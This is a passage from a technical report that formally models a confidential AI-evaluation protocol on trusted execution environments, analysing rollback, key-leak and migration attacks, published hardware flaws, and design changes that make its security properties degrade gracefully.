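| Application | Where the state is | Repair | Time to find the attack | Time to prove the repair |
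|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth | Hardware counter | Increment before checking | 78 seconds | 25 seconds |
| SGXEnabledAccess | Enclave memory | Lock around check and update | 7 seconds | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| BI-SGX | Sealed records | Index inside the record | 36 seconds | 37 seconds |

The computing times are short, but most of the work was manual. Jangid and colleagues wrote each model by hand from the source code or design, and each has 11 to 18 rules and 250 to 450 lines. To get the proofs to finish, they also needed two helper lemmas for Sawtooth and five for each of the others. The proofs apply to the models, so a mistake in translation could hide a flaw in the program. The attacks are more certain because the researchers confirmed them on the real software. Sawtooth's developers fixed the flaw in their system, and BI-SGX's developers planned to change the design.

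The models cover what a malicious host can do with working hardware. The attacker model excludes side channels and speculative-execution attacks such as Foreshadow. The models also require the platform's identity to stay secret, so no sealing key can leak.

### Adding a hardware counter

The worked protocol can use a hardware counter to detect old files, provided it avoids Sawtooth's mistake. Each sealed file now contains the number of runs left and the value of the hardware counter when the enclave sealed it. Step 5 becomes:

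1. The enclave increments the hardware counter and receives the new value *c*.
2. It opens the sealed file and stops unless the file contains *c* − 1 and at least one remaining run.
3. It seals a new file with one run fewer and the value *c*, and then computes the score.

An old file contains a lower value, so the enclave rejects it. If two enclaves receive the current file at the same time, the second one to increment gets *c* + 1 and also stops. The run limit therefore holds against replay.

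The counter check still fails if the sealing key leaks. The attacker opens the latest file, reads the current counter value, and seals a new file with that value and a thousand runs. The hardware counter works correctly, but the enclave accepts the forgery because the counter value is current and only the sealing key shows that an enclave wrote the file.

A program could avoid this by using the hardware counter as the number of runs so far, with no sealed file. But an SGX program has to store its counter's identifier, and Sawtooth keeps it in a sealed file too. An attacker with the sealing key could substitute the identifier of another counter, if the program has ever created one.

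The set_up_once restriction excludes an attack from the model. An enclave that finds no sealed file cannot determine whether this is its first start or the host has hidden the file. If the program responds by creating a new counter, the host gets a full allowance without replaying or forging anything. The modeller can find this attack by deleting the restriction. To prevent it, someone other than the host has to authorise the set-up, for example the two parties by signing a request for it.

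Hardware counters can also lock out honest users. If the power fails after the enclave increments the counter but before the host stores the new file, the only remaining file is out of date and the enclave will never accept it. The run limit still holds, since it only rules out extra runs and does not guarantee that any run will succeed.

*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* notes that commercial enclaves rarely offer such a counter. Its own system, Keyfort, adds counters in software to the trusted layer that manages enclaves. Moving an enclave to another machine is also a problem because the hardware counter stays behind. The system in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) transfers the counter's value with the enclave's other state and stops the process if the new machine does not load it correctly.

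### Proving a counter correct in ProVerif

Tamarin can remove a fact once a rule has used it, but ProVerif's Horn clauses can only add to what the attacker may learn. In *Automated Analysis of Security Protocols with Global State*, Kremer and Künnemann give this as a fundamental reason why some tools cannot handle changing state. According to *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008), the translation into clauses "forgets the number of repetitions of each action". This lets ProVerif cover an unlimited number of sessions, but it can also cause false attacks.

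*A little more conversation, a little less action, a lot more satisfaction* (Cheval, Cortier and Turuani, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small example. Alice encrypts a secret under *k1* and *k2* together. She also sends *k1* and *k2*, each encrypted under a third key *k*. Bob will decrypt only one message under *k* and publish the result. The attacker can therefore get *k1* or *k2* but never both, so the secret is safe.

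ProVerif translates Bob's role into the clause "if the attacker has a message encrypted under *k*, it can learn the contents". A clause can be applied any number of times, so ProVerif applies this one twice, derives both keys and reports a false attack.

GSVerif adds a fresh stamp to Bob's step and an event that records the stamp with the message he received. It then changes the property to be proved from "the secret is safe" to "either the secret is safe or Bob received two different messages under one stamp." The second case is impossible because each stamp is fresh, so proving the new property also proves that the secret is safe. The false attack no longer violates the property, because it requires Bob to receive two different messages under one stamp.

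The `run_limit_unless_replayed` lemma has the same form but a different purpose. Its second alternative is that one file loads twice, which a malicious host can actually cause.

GSVerif treats counters in a similar way. The modeller represents the counter as a private channel holding one number, which a process takes off the channel and replaces with a larger one. GSVerif stamps each reading and adds the impossible alternative that two readings returned the same number. This works only for counters that go up, so a model of the worked protocol should count runs used instead of runs left.

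Cheval and colleagues tested this on about a dozen protocols with changing state. Ordinary ProVerif reported false attacks on most of them, while GSVerif proved nearly all of them automatically, usually in under a second. For one mobile payment protocol, the original Tamarin model and proof took a couple of months, and translating the model for GSVerif took a couple of days.

GSVerif could not prove, without more help, that the server for the YubiKey login device never accepts the same one-time password twice. The proof required induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that if it holds after *n* logins, it holds after *n* + 1. GSVerif also could not prove an injective property of an avionics protocol, similar to the statement that every accepted score has its own run.

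*ProVerif with Lemmas, Induction, Fast Subsumption, and Much More* describes a later overhaul that added lemmas, induction, natural numbers and queries about time to ProVerif itself. This weakens one of Jangid and colleagues' reasons for choosing Tamarin, though their models of threads and locks would still take work to translate.

ProVerif does not track whether a stored value has been replaced. This is accurate for sealed files, because a host can load the same file any number of times, so ordinary ProVerif should find the rollback attack on the worked protocol without any extension. The modeller needs the extensions to prove that adding a hardware counter stops the attack. Without them, ProVerif may treat an old counter value as current and report an attack that the hardware prevents.

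### Keeping the count on other machines

If the hardware has no counter, enclaves on other machines can store the latest state, as in Signal's limit on password guesses. *Formally Verifying a Rollback-Prevention Protocol for TEEs* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) verifies a protocol of this kind called TIKS. It uses 2*f* + 1 enclaves, of which up to *f* may be on malicious hosts, so tolerating one malicious host takes three machines. Malicious hosts can drop, duplicate and reorder messages and crash their enclaves, but the enclaves always follow the program.

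Each piece of state has an index that increases with every update. To save a new version, an enclave updates its own memory, sends the new version to the other enclaves, and waits until at least *f* have stored it. In a second round, it asks those enclaves to confirm that they still have it, and again waits for *f* answers.

After a crash erases its memory, the enclave collects the stored state from *f* + 1 of the other 2*f* enclaves and takes the version with the highest index. At least *f* of those 2*f* had confirmed the last successful update, so at least one of the *f* + 1 replies must contain it. The enclave then writes its recovered state back to the group.

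Wang and colleagues proved this with Ivy, a verifier for distributed protocols. The user supplies statements about the system, called inductive invariants, and Ivy checks that they hold at the start and that every possible step preserves them. The main invariant is that any majority of running enclaves includes one that has the last saved index. It follows that an enclave never recovers an index lower than the last one it successfully saved. The check took 30 seconds on a desktop computer, although finding suitable invariants was hard.

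For the proof, Wang and colleagues simplified the recovery step in two ways. A recovering enclave in the model reads the other enclaves' memory directly, whereas a real one sends requests and waits for replies. The modeled enclave also writes its state back before rebuilding its memory, the reverse of the real order. They argue that neither change affects the core of the protocol. That seems reasonable for the overlap argument, but the first change removes the messages in which a malicious host might replay an old reply, so the proof does not show that the real protocol rejects such replies.

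The model also tracks only the index, not the state itself. If an enclave crashes partway through an update, it may later save a different state under the same index, and TIKS leaves the application to resolve the conflict. This is harmless for a run counter, because the only valid successor of "three runs left" is "two runs left". But the enclave must wait until the update succeeds before it releases a score.

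In the worked protocol, the group can keep the count in place of the sealed file. The evaluation enclave fetches the current count from the group at every start, including the first, so a host cannot restore the allowance by hiding a file or repeating the set-up. An attacker who steals the sealing key then has nothing to forge, unless the key also lets them obtain the attestation key and pose as members of the group.

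Each row of the table gives the verdicts on the run limit, assuming that the attacker has only the ability in that row. The last column also assumes that at most *f* of the group's hosts are malicious and that recovery works as in the Ivy model.

| What the attacker does | Sealed file only | Sealed file with hardware counter | Count held by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an old file | Fails | Holds | Holds |
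| Runs two enclaves at once from the same count | Fails | Holds | Not settled by the Ivy proof |
| Writes a file with a stolen sealing key | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Repeats the set-up | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The second row remains open for the group because the Ivy model has only one enclave for each name. The model does not cover a host that runs two copies of an enclave under the same name, so the group would need another rule that only one copy can claim each run.

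The hosts must also be independent. If the developer operates all three machines in a group that tolerates one malicious host, the developer can erase the count by crashing them all. The safe response is for the program to refuse further runs, because starting a new count would give the developer a full allowance again.

### Proving that a key stays secret, and asking what happens if it leaks

Published models often treat the secrecy of sealing keys as something to prove. For *PRA-TLS*, a protocol that uses a sealing key to link two components on one machine, Tamarin proved a lemma that the attacker never obtains any sealing key. The lemma has no exception clause, so it would be false if the model contained a rule that leaks such a key.

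The result is useful because it shows that the protocol's own messages do not expose the key. It says nothing about a key stolen through a hardware flaw, and the defence against relays depends on that key. Suppose a malicious application has the sealing key of machine A:

1. The verifier's nonce reaches the enclave on machine A, which passes it to the application and asks for evidence about the machine's software.
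2. The application forwards the nonce to machine B, which runs the expected software, and receives genuine evidence.
3. It encrypts the nonce with A's stolen key and gives the result to A's enclave together with B's evidence.
4. The enclave checks the encrypted nonce, finds that it matches, and sends B's evidence to the verifier. The verifier accepts it if it also trusts the key that signed B's evidence.

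A modeller could look for this attack by adding a leak rule for the sealing key and rerunning the relay lemmas. The unconditional secrecy lemma would fail, as it should, and the relay lemmas would need an exception for a leak on the machine in question. *PRA-TLS* also leaves the reuse of old state after a reboot to future work.

The three repairs that Jangid and colleagues proved give different results under the same test. In BI-SGX, an attacker with the sealing key could read every record and write false ones with any index, so the repair would fail. Sawtooth's sealed file contains the node's private signing key, so an attacker with the sealing key could sign in the node's name without using an enclave. The lock in SGXEnabledAccess would still work, because the program keeps the number that the lock protects in enclave memory and never seals it.

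## When the compromise happens, who hosts the machine, and combined failures

Suppose an attacker steals a key in June. A developer whose weights were evaluated in March wants to know whether those weights are still secret, and one planning an evaluation for July wants to know whether anyone can make the machine safe again.

The March case is about forward secrecy, which here means that *w* and *t* from a finished session stay secret even if a key leaks later. The July case is about recovery after compromise, which means that sessions begun after some repair are secure, even though the attacker keeps everything it has learned. A model needs leak rules to express either property. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a collection of models of standard security properties for both verifiers, omits key-reveal rules from one model to examine authentication separately from forward secrecy.

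### Keys that leak after the session

The worked protocol has forward secrecy against a leaked attestation key once both parties have accepted the evidence in step 3, provided that the enclave erases *ck*. An attacker who obtained a surviving copy could still decrypt recorded ciphertexts, so the program has to overwrite *ck* once it has signed the score. Shutting down the enclave is not enough, since Foreshadow could read enclaves that were not running.

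Two of the earlier leak rules make opposite assumptions about erasure. Read_breach needs the Ready fact, which the enclave uses up when the inputs arrive, so the attacker cannot read *ck* afterwards. Leak_channel_key reads a persistent fact, so the attacker can take *ck* years later. To model a program that erases its key, the modeller can make the scoring rule record Erased(*p*, *ck*) and add a restriction:

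```
restriction erased_keys_cannot_leak:
  "All p ck #i #j. LeakChan(p,ck)@i & Erased(p,ck)@j ==> #i < #j"
```

Somebody still has to check that the real program overwrites every copy.

Sealed data has no forward secrecy, because a sealing key stolen in June also decrypts files sealed in March. An exception clause for sealed secrets therefore can't require the key to leak before the data is sealed. In the worked protocol, the attacker would learn only old values of the run counter.

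### What old evidence still proves

A late leak of the attestation key does not affect the two parties, who checked the evidence while the key was safe, but it does affect a regulator or customer who first sees the evidence in July. By then the attacker can make a new key pair, sign evidence for it that includes the March nonces, and attach any score. The regulator cannot distinguish this from the real record. A developer who dislikes its real score can also claim that somebody forged it.

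The real record keeps its value if the parties published or timestamped it before the leak. *Attestable Audit* points to an existing design for a public, append-only ledger that records signed claims and returns receipts. For the worked protocol, the ledger entry must contain the signed score as well as the evidence. Otherwise, someone who later obtained *ck* could attach a different score to an authentic entry.

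In the following lemma, *x* is the complete record, Logged marks its entry in the ledger, and OutsiderAccept marks a third party checking it:

```
lemma logged_score_is_genuine:
  "All x p a b s #i #j.
     Logged(x)@i & OutsiderAccept(x,p,a,b,s)@j ==>
       (Ex w t #k. Scored(p,a,b,w,t,s)@k & #k < #i)
       | (Ex #r. LeakAtt(p)@r & #r < #i)
       | (Ex ck #r. LeakChan(p,ck)@r & #r < #i)"
```

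By a hand analysis, this holds when those two keys are the only secrets that can leak. In practice, nobody knows when a secret theft took place. Someone could have used WireTap's method before researchers disclosed it, so the regulator has to judge whether the entry is old enough.

*Attestable Audit* takes a stricter approach to firmware flaws. Once the chip maker revokes a firmware version, certificates issued under it no longer pass, and the developer has to rerun the audit on a repaired machine. This is safer than guessing a date, but in an evaluation between rivals, both parties must send their secrets again and allow another run.

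### Recovery and versioned keys

If a channel key leaks, the next enclave automatically replaces it by generating a new one. If a sealing key tied to the exact program leaks, the parties can release a changed program, which will have a new measurement and therefore a new sealing key. They would then have to carry over the run count safely, since the new program cannot open the old file. Neither repair makes leaked data secret again. An evaluator whose questions leaked can write new ones, but a developer whose model leaked would have to train another.

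An attestation key is harder to replace because it belongs to the machine. AMD's early enclaves signed evidence with one fixed key per chip. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and forge evidence for a machine with current firmware. AMD's SEV-SNP ties the key to the firmware version.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains the scheme. Each chip contains a secret root seed. At start-up, code built permanently into the chip hashes this seed a number of times that depends on the firmware version, and passes on only the result. Simplified to one layer of firmware, with versions from 0 to 255, the seeds are:

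- *s*₂₅₅ = the root seed
- *s*ᵥ₋₁ = h(*s*ᵥ)

An attacker who breaks version 3 gets *s*₃ and can hash it to get *s*₂, but would have to invert the hash to get *s*₄. The real design continues the chain through the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, each with its own version number.

Newer firmware can compute older keys by design. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that after an update, a machine may keep signing with its previous key until AMD's servers offer a certificate for the new one. Evidence therefore includes both the firmware version that is running and the version whose key signed the evidence.

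The scheme protects only a party that rejects old versions. AMD lists the minimum SEV firmware version for its Fabricked fix as 28 on one processor family and 5 on a newer one. The newest evidence format also records which fixes are active. AMD says a protected virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that a fix against malicious microcode is in place.

The worked protocol has no such check, so a firmware update would not end an attack on it. The attacker would present the certificate for the old version, and the parties would accept it.

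Three versions are enough to model the idea. Version '3' stands for the root seed, and each attestation key comes from the seed for its version:

```
rule Make_versioned_machine:
  [ Fr(~p), Fr(~root) ]
  -->
  [ !Seed(~p, '3', ~root),
    !Seed(~p, '2', h(~root)),
    !Seed(~p, '1', h(h(~root))) ]

rule Leak_seed:
  [ !Seed(p, v, sd) ]
  --[ LeakSeed(p, v) ]->
  [ Out(sd) ]

lemma weights_after_update:
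  "All p w #i #j. DevSentV(p,'2',w)@i & K(w)@j ==>
     (Ex #r. LeakSeed(p,'2')@r & #r < #i)
     | (Ex #r. LeakSeed(p,'3')@r & #r < #i)"
```

DevSentV also records the version in the certificate. If each session uses fresh weights and nothing else leaks, the lemma can be proved by hand. Its exception clause does not list a leak of version '1', so the lemma captures recovery by update: a developer who insists on version '2' is safe from that leak.

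### The Milan extraction

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how two researchers used only software to extract the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

They first rolled the chip's security processor back to firmware from before a 2021 fix and ran their own code on it. This gave them only the seed for the lowest version, and the hash chain kept them from computing the seed for any newer version, as AMD intended. But AMD had protected the stored root seed against reading and not against writing, which allowed the researchers to recover it.

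In the model, this is LeakSeed(*p*, '3'). An attacker with the root seed can derive the key for any version by hashing it, including versions AMD has not released, so requiring a minimum version no longer excludes anything. Updating that chip later does not help either, because the new key comes from the same seed. The attacker can also reinstall current firmware and keep the stolen seed.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that newer firmware has prevented since 2021. It does not mention seed extraction. In a reply quoted by the researchers, AMD said the second step needed no action because it depends on the first.

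That reply is unconvincing when the attacker is the host, because the host chooses the firmware. According to the researchers, nothing on Milan stops the host from going back to the vulnerable version. The 2021 fix relied on versioned keys to make such a downgrade useless, but the second step defeats those keys.

The damage is limited because each chip has its own root seed, so the attacker must repeat the extraction on every chip it wants to impersonate. AMD also certifies each processor family separately, so a Milan seed cannot produce evidence for a newer family. The parties could refuse Milan machines. Most of the researchers' proposed repairs would change the chip or its permanent start-up code, so they would mainly protect later processors.

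### Moving an enclave to a vulnerable machine

Evidence can also mislead when every key is safe. Cloud companies move running virtual machines from one computer to another, and SEV-SNP supports this for protected ones. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, used Tamarin to find what they call a back-and-forth migration attack:

1. The host runs the virtual machine on a computer with vulnerable firmware.
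2. Just before the virtual machine requests evidence, the host moves it to an updated computer.
3. The updated computer signs correct evidence with its own version number.
4. The host moves the virtual machine back.

The property that fails is that the virtual machine has only ever run on the firmware version given in the evidence. To fix this, the migration agent, a separate protected virtual machine that handles the transfer, compares the firmware versions of the two computers and blocks the move if they differ. With this check, Tamarin proved the property. In practice, the rule should allow moves to newer firmware, but requiring equal versions kept the model simple.

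AMD's specification makes the agent responsible for enforcing a migration policy but does not define one, so the protection depends on who writes the agent. Paradžik and colleagues did not try the attack on real hardware because open-source tools did not yet fully support migration. Their model allows at most two migrations and leaves out firmware updates.

In the worked protocol, moving the enclave once is enough to expose the secrets. The enclave attests on a sound machine, both parties send their secrets, and the host then moves the enclave to a machine it can breach. A named list of machines does not prevent this if the parties check it only in step 3. The exception clause must also cover every machine on which the enclave later runs, because DevSent(*p*, *w*) names the machine that attested and the breach happens on another. The parties can avoid the problem by accepting only evidence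 whose policy field forbids migration.

### Who holds the machine

AMD excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model, which amounts to trusting whoever holds the hardware. But as Asad and colleagues point out, the same company usually runs the hypervisor, which SEV-SNP treats as untrusted.

The table gives the gains from each compromise on a machine that the named party holds:

| Compromise | Developer is host | Evaluator is host | Outside company is host |
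|---|---|---|---|
| Read breach or leaked channel key | Learns the tests and can sign a high score | Learns the weights and can sign a low score | Learns both secrets and can sign any score |
| Full breach | Same, and controls the program | Same, and controls the program | Same, and controls the program |
| Leaked attestation key | Can impersonate the enclave to the evaluator | Can impersonate the enclave to the developer | Can impersonate the enclave to both |
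| Leaked sealing key or old sealed file | Extra runs to test guesses about the questions | Extra runs to probe the weights | Nothing, unless it works with one of the parties |

An outside company gains nothing from extra runs alone because each run needs signed inputs from both parties.

A leaked attestation key is the only compromise in the table that does not require access to the host's machine. Either rival can extract a key from its own server, such as a used Milan machine, but must then get between the other party and the real enclave. A host can do this easily, while an outsider would need control of part of the network or influence over which address the parties use.

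The host can also cheat without breaking anything, because it carries the enclave's messages. A developer acting as host can see a poor score, discard it and blame a power failure. None of the five properties rules this out, and SEV-SNP does not guarantee that a program will finish. The run limit allows the developer few retries, but a developer who can also restore the old counter can repeat the evaluation with different weights until they like the score. *Attestable Audit* warns of a similar problem, in which a developer runs many audits and shows only the favourable ones.

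*Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host with no reason to forge results or collect secrets, and considers cloud companies natural candidates. This is the best of the three arrangements, but the host's neutrality needs checking, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models as well as rent out computers. A guarded building also doesn't protect against a software attack by the cloud company itself, such as Fabricked.

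The signing key that AMD gives cloud providers does not include the chip's identifier. If the parties accept only one provider's key, a rival's own server no longer passes attestation. But the parties cannot check the evidence against a list of individual machines, and a leak probably endangers every machine on which the provider uses the key. The exception clause would therefore have to name the provider instead of the machine.

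### Combined failures

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no published symbolic model of confidential model evaluation with leak rules. The closest work is *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a system that proves facts about language models, including their evaluation results, on Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Its Tamarin model covers datasets held in memory or read from disk, with public or private outputs. The model assumes that the quoting enclave, the TDX firmware and the protected virtual machine are trustworthy, and one lemma states without exception that the signing keys stay secret.

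Before adding a leak of the quoting enclave's signing key to that model, a modeller would have to remove a fact from the verifier's rule. The rule requires this fact in addition to the signed message from the network, and only the genuine signing rule produces it. If the fact remained, an attacker with the key could forge a message but not the fact, so the lemma on authentic evidence would still hold.

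Models of related systems do include compromised keys. *TNIC* (2025), a design for trusted network cards, has a Tamarin rule that reveals one card's private key, and Sabanic and colleagues let long-term secrets leak in their model of cloud functions. The enclave model in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* has an explicit attestation key, so a modeller could add a similar rule to reveal it.

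For the worked protocol as written, combining the compromises in this report breaks no properties beyond those they break separately. But a leaked attestation key and an old sealed file together break all five properties, as a full breach does, even though the attacker never enters the evaluation enclave.

Pairs become more interesting when a protocol has a second safeguard. Suppose the parties accept a score only if *ck* has signed it and labelled evidence also contains it. Consider a session in which no attestation key leaks until both parties have accepted the enclave's public key:

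- If only *ck* leaks, the attacker learns the weights and tests but cannot produce evidence for a false score.
- If only the attestation key leaks, the attacker can produce that evidence but cannot sign the score with *ck*.
- If both leak before the parties accept a score, the attacker can send each party any score it likes. Result integrity and agreement fail, although neither leak breaks them alone.

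This also shows a drawback of moving the score into evidence without keeping the signature from *ck*. The protocol then depends on the attestation key until the end of the session, whereas the protocol as written stops depending on it after step 3.

The other pair combines an outdated machine with migration. Suppose the parties require current firmware but allow the enclave to move. An attacker who can fully breach only outdated machines gains nothing, because evidence from those machines fails the version check. Moving the enclave between sound machines is also harmless. But an attacker who can move the enclave to an outdated machine after the parties send their inputs can read both secrets and control the score.

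The final table collects the verdicts, which apply to the worked protocol as written except in the last two rows. "Only with labelled evidence" means the property fails for the protocol as written but holds if labelled evidence carries the score and no attestation key leaks.

| Compromise | Weight secrecy | Test secrecy | Result integrity | Agreement | Run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own program in an enclave | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
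| Relayed evidence, no leak | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Read breach | Fails | Fails | Only with labelled evidence | Only with labelled evidence | Fails if the attacker reads the sealing key |
| Full breach | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation key leaks before step 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds, counting genuine runs only |
| Attestation key leaks after both parties finish step 3 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
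| Channel key leaks | Fails | Fails | Only with labelled evidence | Only with labelled evidence | Holds, counting genuine runs only |
| Sealing key leaks | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Host returns an old sealed file | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Pair: channel key, and attestation key after step 3, with both required for a score | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds, counting genuine runs only |
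| Pair: full breach of an outdated machine, and migration to it, with a version check | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

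## Designing the protocol so that one failure does not lose everything

In the worked protocol as written, a single leaked attestation key or channel key can expose the weights and the tests and make the score untrustworthy. A better design would require an attacker to combine several compromises, or would limit what the attacker gains from each one.

A change to the protocol makes a property degrade more gracefully if it stops at least one set of compromises from breaking the property and lets no new set break it. The attacker then needs a larger set to break the same property, or breaks fewer properties with the same set. In a lemma, the exception clause becomes narrower, for example changing from "the attestation key leaked" to "the attestation key and another key both leaked".

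The comparison is fair only if the modeller writes a leak rule for every key the change introduces. Otherwise, Tamarin treats the new key as impossible to steal. Some changes protect one property but weaken another, and then neither design is better by this definition.

### An identity key outside the enclave

The repair for the diversion attacks, a second signature over pk(*ck*), *a* and *b* made with the host's long-term identity key, also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen attestation key. The event LeakId(*h*) marks the moment when the attacker obtains the identity key of host *h* or gets the host to misuse it. If each session uses fresh weights and only long-term keys leak, the exception clause for weight secrecy changes like this:

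```
before:  Ex #r. LeakAtt(p)@r & #r < #i
after:   Ex #r #v. LeakAtt(p)@r & LeakId(h)@v & #r < #i & #v < #i
```

This adds one signature per session, and the parties need a reliable way to learn the public key. A dishonest host has the identity key from the start, so the exception is as wide as before against such a host.

### A list of machines and proof of where they are

A named list narrows the exception from "some certified machine lost its key" to "a listed machine lost its key". The list is only as good as the parties' knowledge of who can open those machines. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe a way to get that knowledge from the cloud provider. It uses a TPM, a security chip separate from the main processor:

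1. The provider certifies the key inside each machine's TPM.
2. As the machine starts, it records hashes of its firmware and host software in the TPM. A virtual TPM then receives a signing key that works only while those records match approved software.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of that key's public half in its own evidence.
4. The verifier checks the evidence and the virtual TPM's statement, and confirms that both report the same start-up measurements.

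This prevents a host from running the virtual machine on its own server while forwarding the TPM requests to a machine in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues proved this by hand and built the system on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. On ordinary rented virtual machines, the provider operates the virtual TPM, so the link depends on the provider's honesty. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the run-time measurements that the comparison needs.

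Their proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's evidence. An attacker with a leaked attestation key could rent a genuine cloud machine, start the evaluation program there, and collect a valid TPM statement. The attacker could then use the leaked key to forge processor evidence containing the hash of that machine's TPM key and matching measurements. To stop this, the list should pair each processor's identifier with the TPM in the same machine, and the parties should check the pair.

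These tools are at an early stage. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Proof of Cloud Alliance has not yet deployed the TPM-based part of its register. Intel has published its format for ownership statements but not the tooling. The format is useful after a suspected theft because a factory reset gives the platform a new identifier, which invalidates old statements.

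Even a perfect list does not protect against the provider itself. Rezabek and colleagues trust the provider because they expect the harm to its reputation from a physical attack to outweigh any gain. That argument is weaker if the provider competes with the developer whose weights it holds.

### Commitments before the run

To stop a dishonest developer from training on stolen tests before it sends its weights, each party first sends a signed commitment, here a hash of its input and a random value. The random value stops the other party from confirming a guess about the input, such as that *w* is a model it already has. Each party waits for the other's commitment before sending its input, and the enclave refuses any input that does not match its commitment.

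Let EvalAccept record the commitment *c* that the evaluator had received when it sent its tests. The new property, if the score also travels in labelled evidence, is:

```
lemma weights_fixed_before_tests:
  "All p c a b t s #i. EvalAccept(p,c,a,b,t,s)@i ==>
     (Ex w r #j. Scored(p,a,b,w,t,s)@j & c = h(<w,r>))
     | (Ex #r. FullBreach(p)@r & #r < #i)
     | (Ex #r. LeakAtt(p)@r & #r < #i)"
```

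Before the change, a read breach or a leaked channel key was enough to let the developer choose its weights after seeing the tests. The new clause includes neither compromise. The change adds one exchange of messages and the time needed to hash the weights.

The commitment protects only the current session. A developer who reads the test questions in one session can train a model on them and commit to that model in a later session, so the evaluator needs new questions after any suspected breach. The commitment also does not prove that customers will receive the same model.

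### Two proofs of the score and a short-lived key

Suppose the parties have accepted a genuine channel key and require both a signature from *ck* and labelled evidence over the score. The exception for result integrity then requires both LeakChan(*p*, *ck*) and LeakAtt(*p*), instead of LeakChan(*p*, *ck*) alone. The enclave has to request evidence twice per run. Secrecy does not improve, a full breach still defeats both checks, and on SGX the two keys may well leak together.

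If each run uses a fresh *ck* and the enclave erases it afterwards, the secrecy exception covers only a key that leaked before the enclave erased it, instead of one that leaked at any time. However, every run then needs new evidence.

This matters even when the hardware works. CyberInsider reported in 2026 that researchers at V12 had extracted the private channel key from the enclave in which Signal matches users' address books. They found two bugs in Signal's code. One let a malicious host read enclave memory by starting two workers for the same part of the database, and the other let it run its own code inside the enclave. With the key, the host could have impersonated the enclave and decrypted users' queries. Signal has fixed both bugs.

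The read breach and full breach rules must therefore model bugs in the evaluation program as well as flaws in the chip. Using a fresh key for each run would limit the damage from each extraction to one run, but an attacker with a working exploit could extract the next run's key too.

### Counting runs outside the enclave

The parties can rule out all four attacks on the sealed run counter by keeping the count themselves. Each party gives the session the next number *n*, signs that number together with its input, sends only one input per number, and stops at the agreed limit. The enclave requires the parties' numbers to match and stores nothing on disk.

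```
lemma one_run_per_number:
  "All p q n #i #j. Run(p,n)@i & Run(q,n)@j ==>
     #i = #j
     | (Ex o #r. FullBreach(o)@r)"
```

The hand argument for this is that each party encrypts its input for number *n* to one channel key, and the enclave with that key produces one score. The earlier exceptions for replayed files and a leaked sealing key are no longer needed. The limit now also applies across machines, so an attacker who owns ten servers gets no extra runs.

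In exchange, each party must store its count reliably, and a run that crashes still uses up its number. A company that restores its server from an old backup would roll back its own counter, and a service that runs on several servers needs one count shared by all of them.

A developer who hosts the enclave and can rewind its working memory might return it to the moment before the weights arrived, then submit other weights against the same tests. Commitments prevent this if the evaluator's signature covers the developer's commitment to the weights. The enclave will then accept only those weights, and a deterministic program will return the same score on every run.

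### Publishing evidence to expose a stolen key

With all of these measures in place, the parties could still trust a stolen key for years without knowing it. Milner, Cremers and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, studied how a protocol can detect misuse without false alarms, so that software can revoke a key immediately. They proved that participants can observe misuse in only three ways:

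- They receive a message that could not occur in any honest run.
- They receive messages that are each possible but contradict one another.
- They receive a message that could exist only if they had done something they did not do.

A host can use its own records in the last of these ways, because evidence is genuine only if the host's machine signed it. Suppose the developer and the evaluator publish a hash of each piece of evidence they accept, and the host keeps a hash of each piece its machine has signed. Alarm(*p*, *x*) means that the host has found published evidence *x* that carries the machine's signature but is missing from the host's records.

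```
lemma alarm_means_theft:
  "All p x #i. Alarm(p,x)@i ==>
     (Ex #r. LeakAtt(p)@r & #r < #i)"
```

This holds as long as the host's records are complete. If a crash erases part of them, the host may raise a false alarm. Publishing adds little overhead, but the log reveals when evaluations take place.

Publication protects later sessions if the parties remove the machine from their list after an alarm, but it does not recover the weights from the session in which the thief first used the key. For the later sessions, the exception narrows from "the key had leaked" to "the key had leaked and nobody had yet raised an alarm".

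A dishonest host would stay silent. Other people could still check for contradictions if each piece of evidence contained a number or a hash of the previous piece, as Milner and colleagues propose for web certificates. A thief's forgery would then have the same number as a genuine piece. But if a rival extracts a key from its own server and never uses that server again, no genuine evidence will conflict with the forgeries. Nobody can detect this misuse from the messages, so the parties need the named list to exclude such a server from the start.

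The same work shows a weakness in the run numbers. An attacker with both parties' signing keys could hold extra sessions with the evaluator, then the same number with the developer, so that their counts matched again. If each session includes a hash of all earlier ones, the attack leaves the two parties with permanently different histories, and they will notice when they next communicate without the attacker in between.

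### Splitting a key across vendors

All the measures so far rely on one enclave to hold both secrets. Secret sharing avoids a single holder by dividing a secret into pieces, so that a chosen number of them recover it and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. One way to split a key *k* into three pieces that are all needed to recover it is to choose random numbers *x* and *y* and give out *x*, *y* and *k* − *x* − *y*.

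Signal designed SVR3, its third key-recovery system, so that one failure does not lose everything. SVR3 lets users who lose their phones recover an encryption key with a PIN. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues) describes three groups of enclaves, which use Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's, and Nitro in Amazon's.

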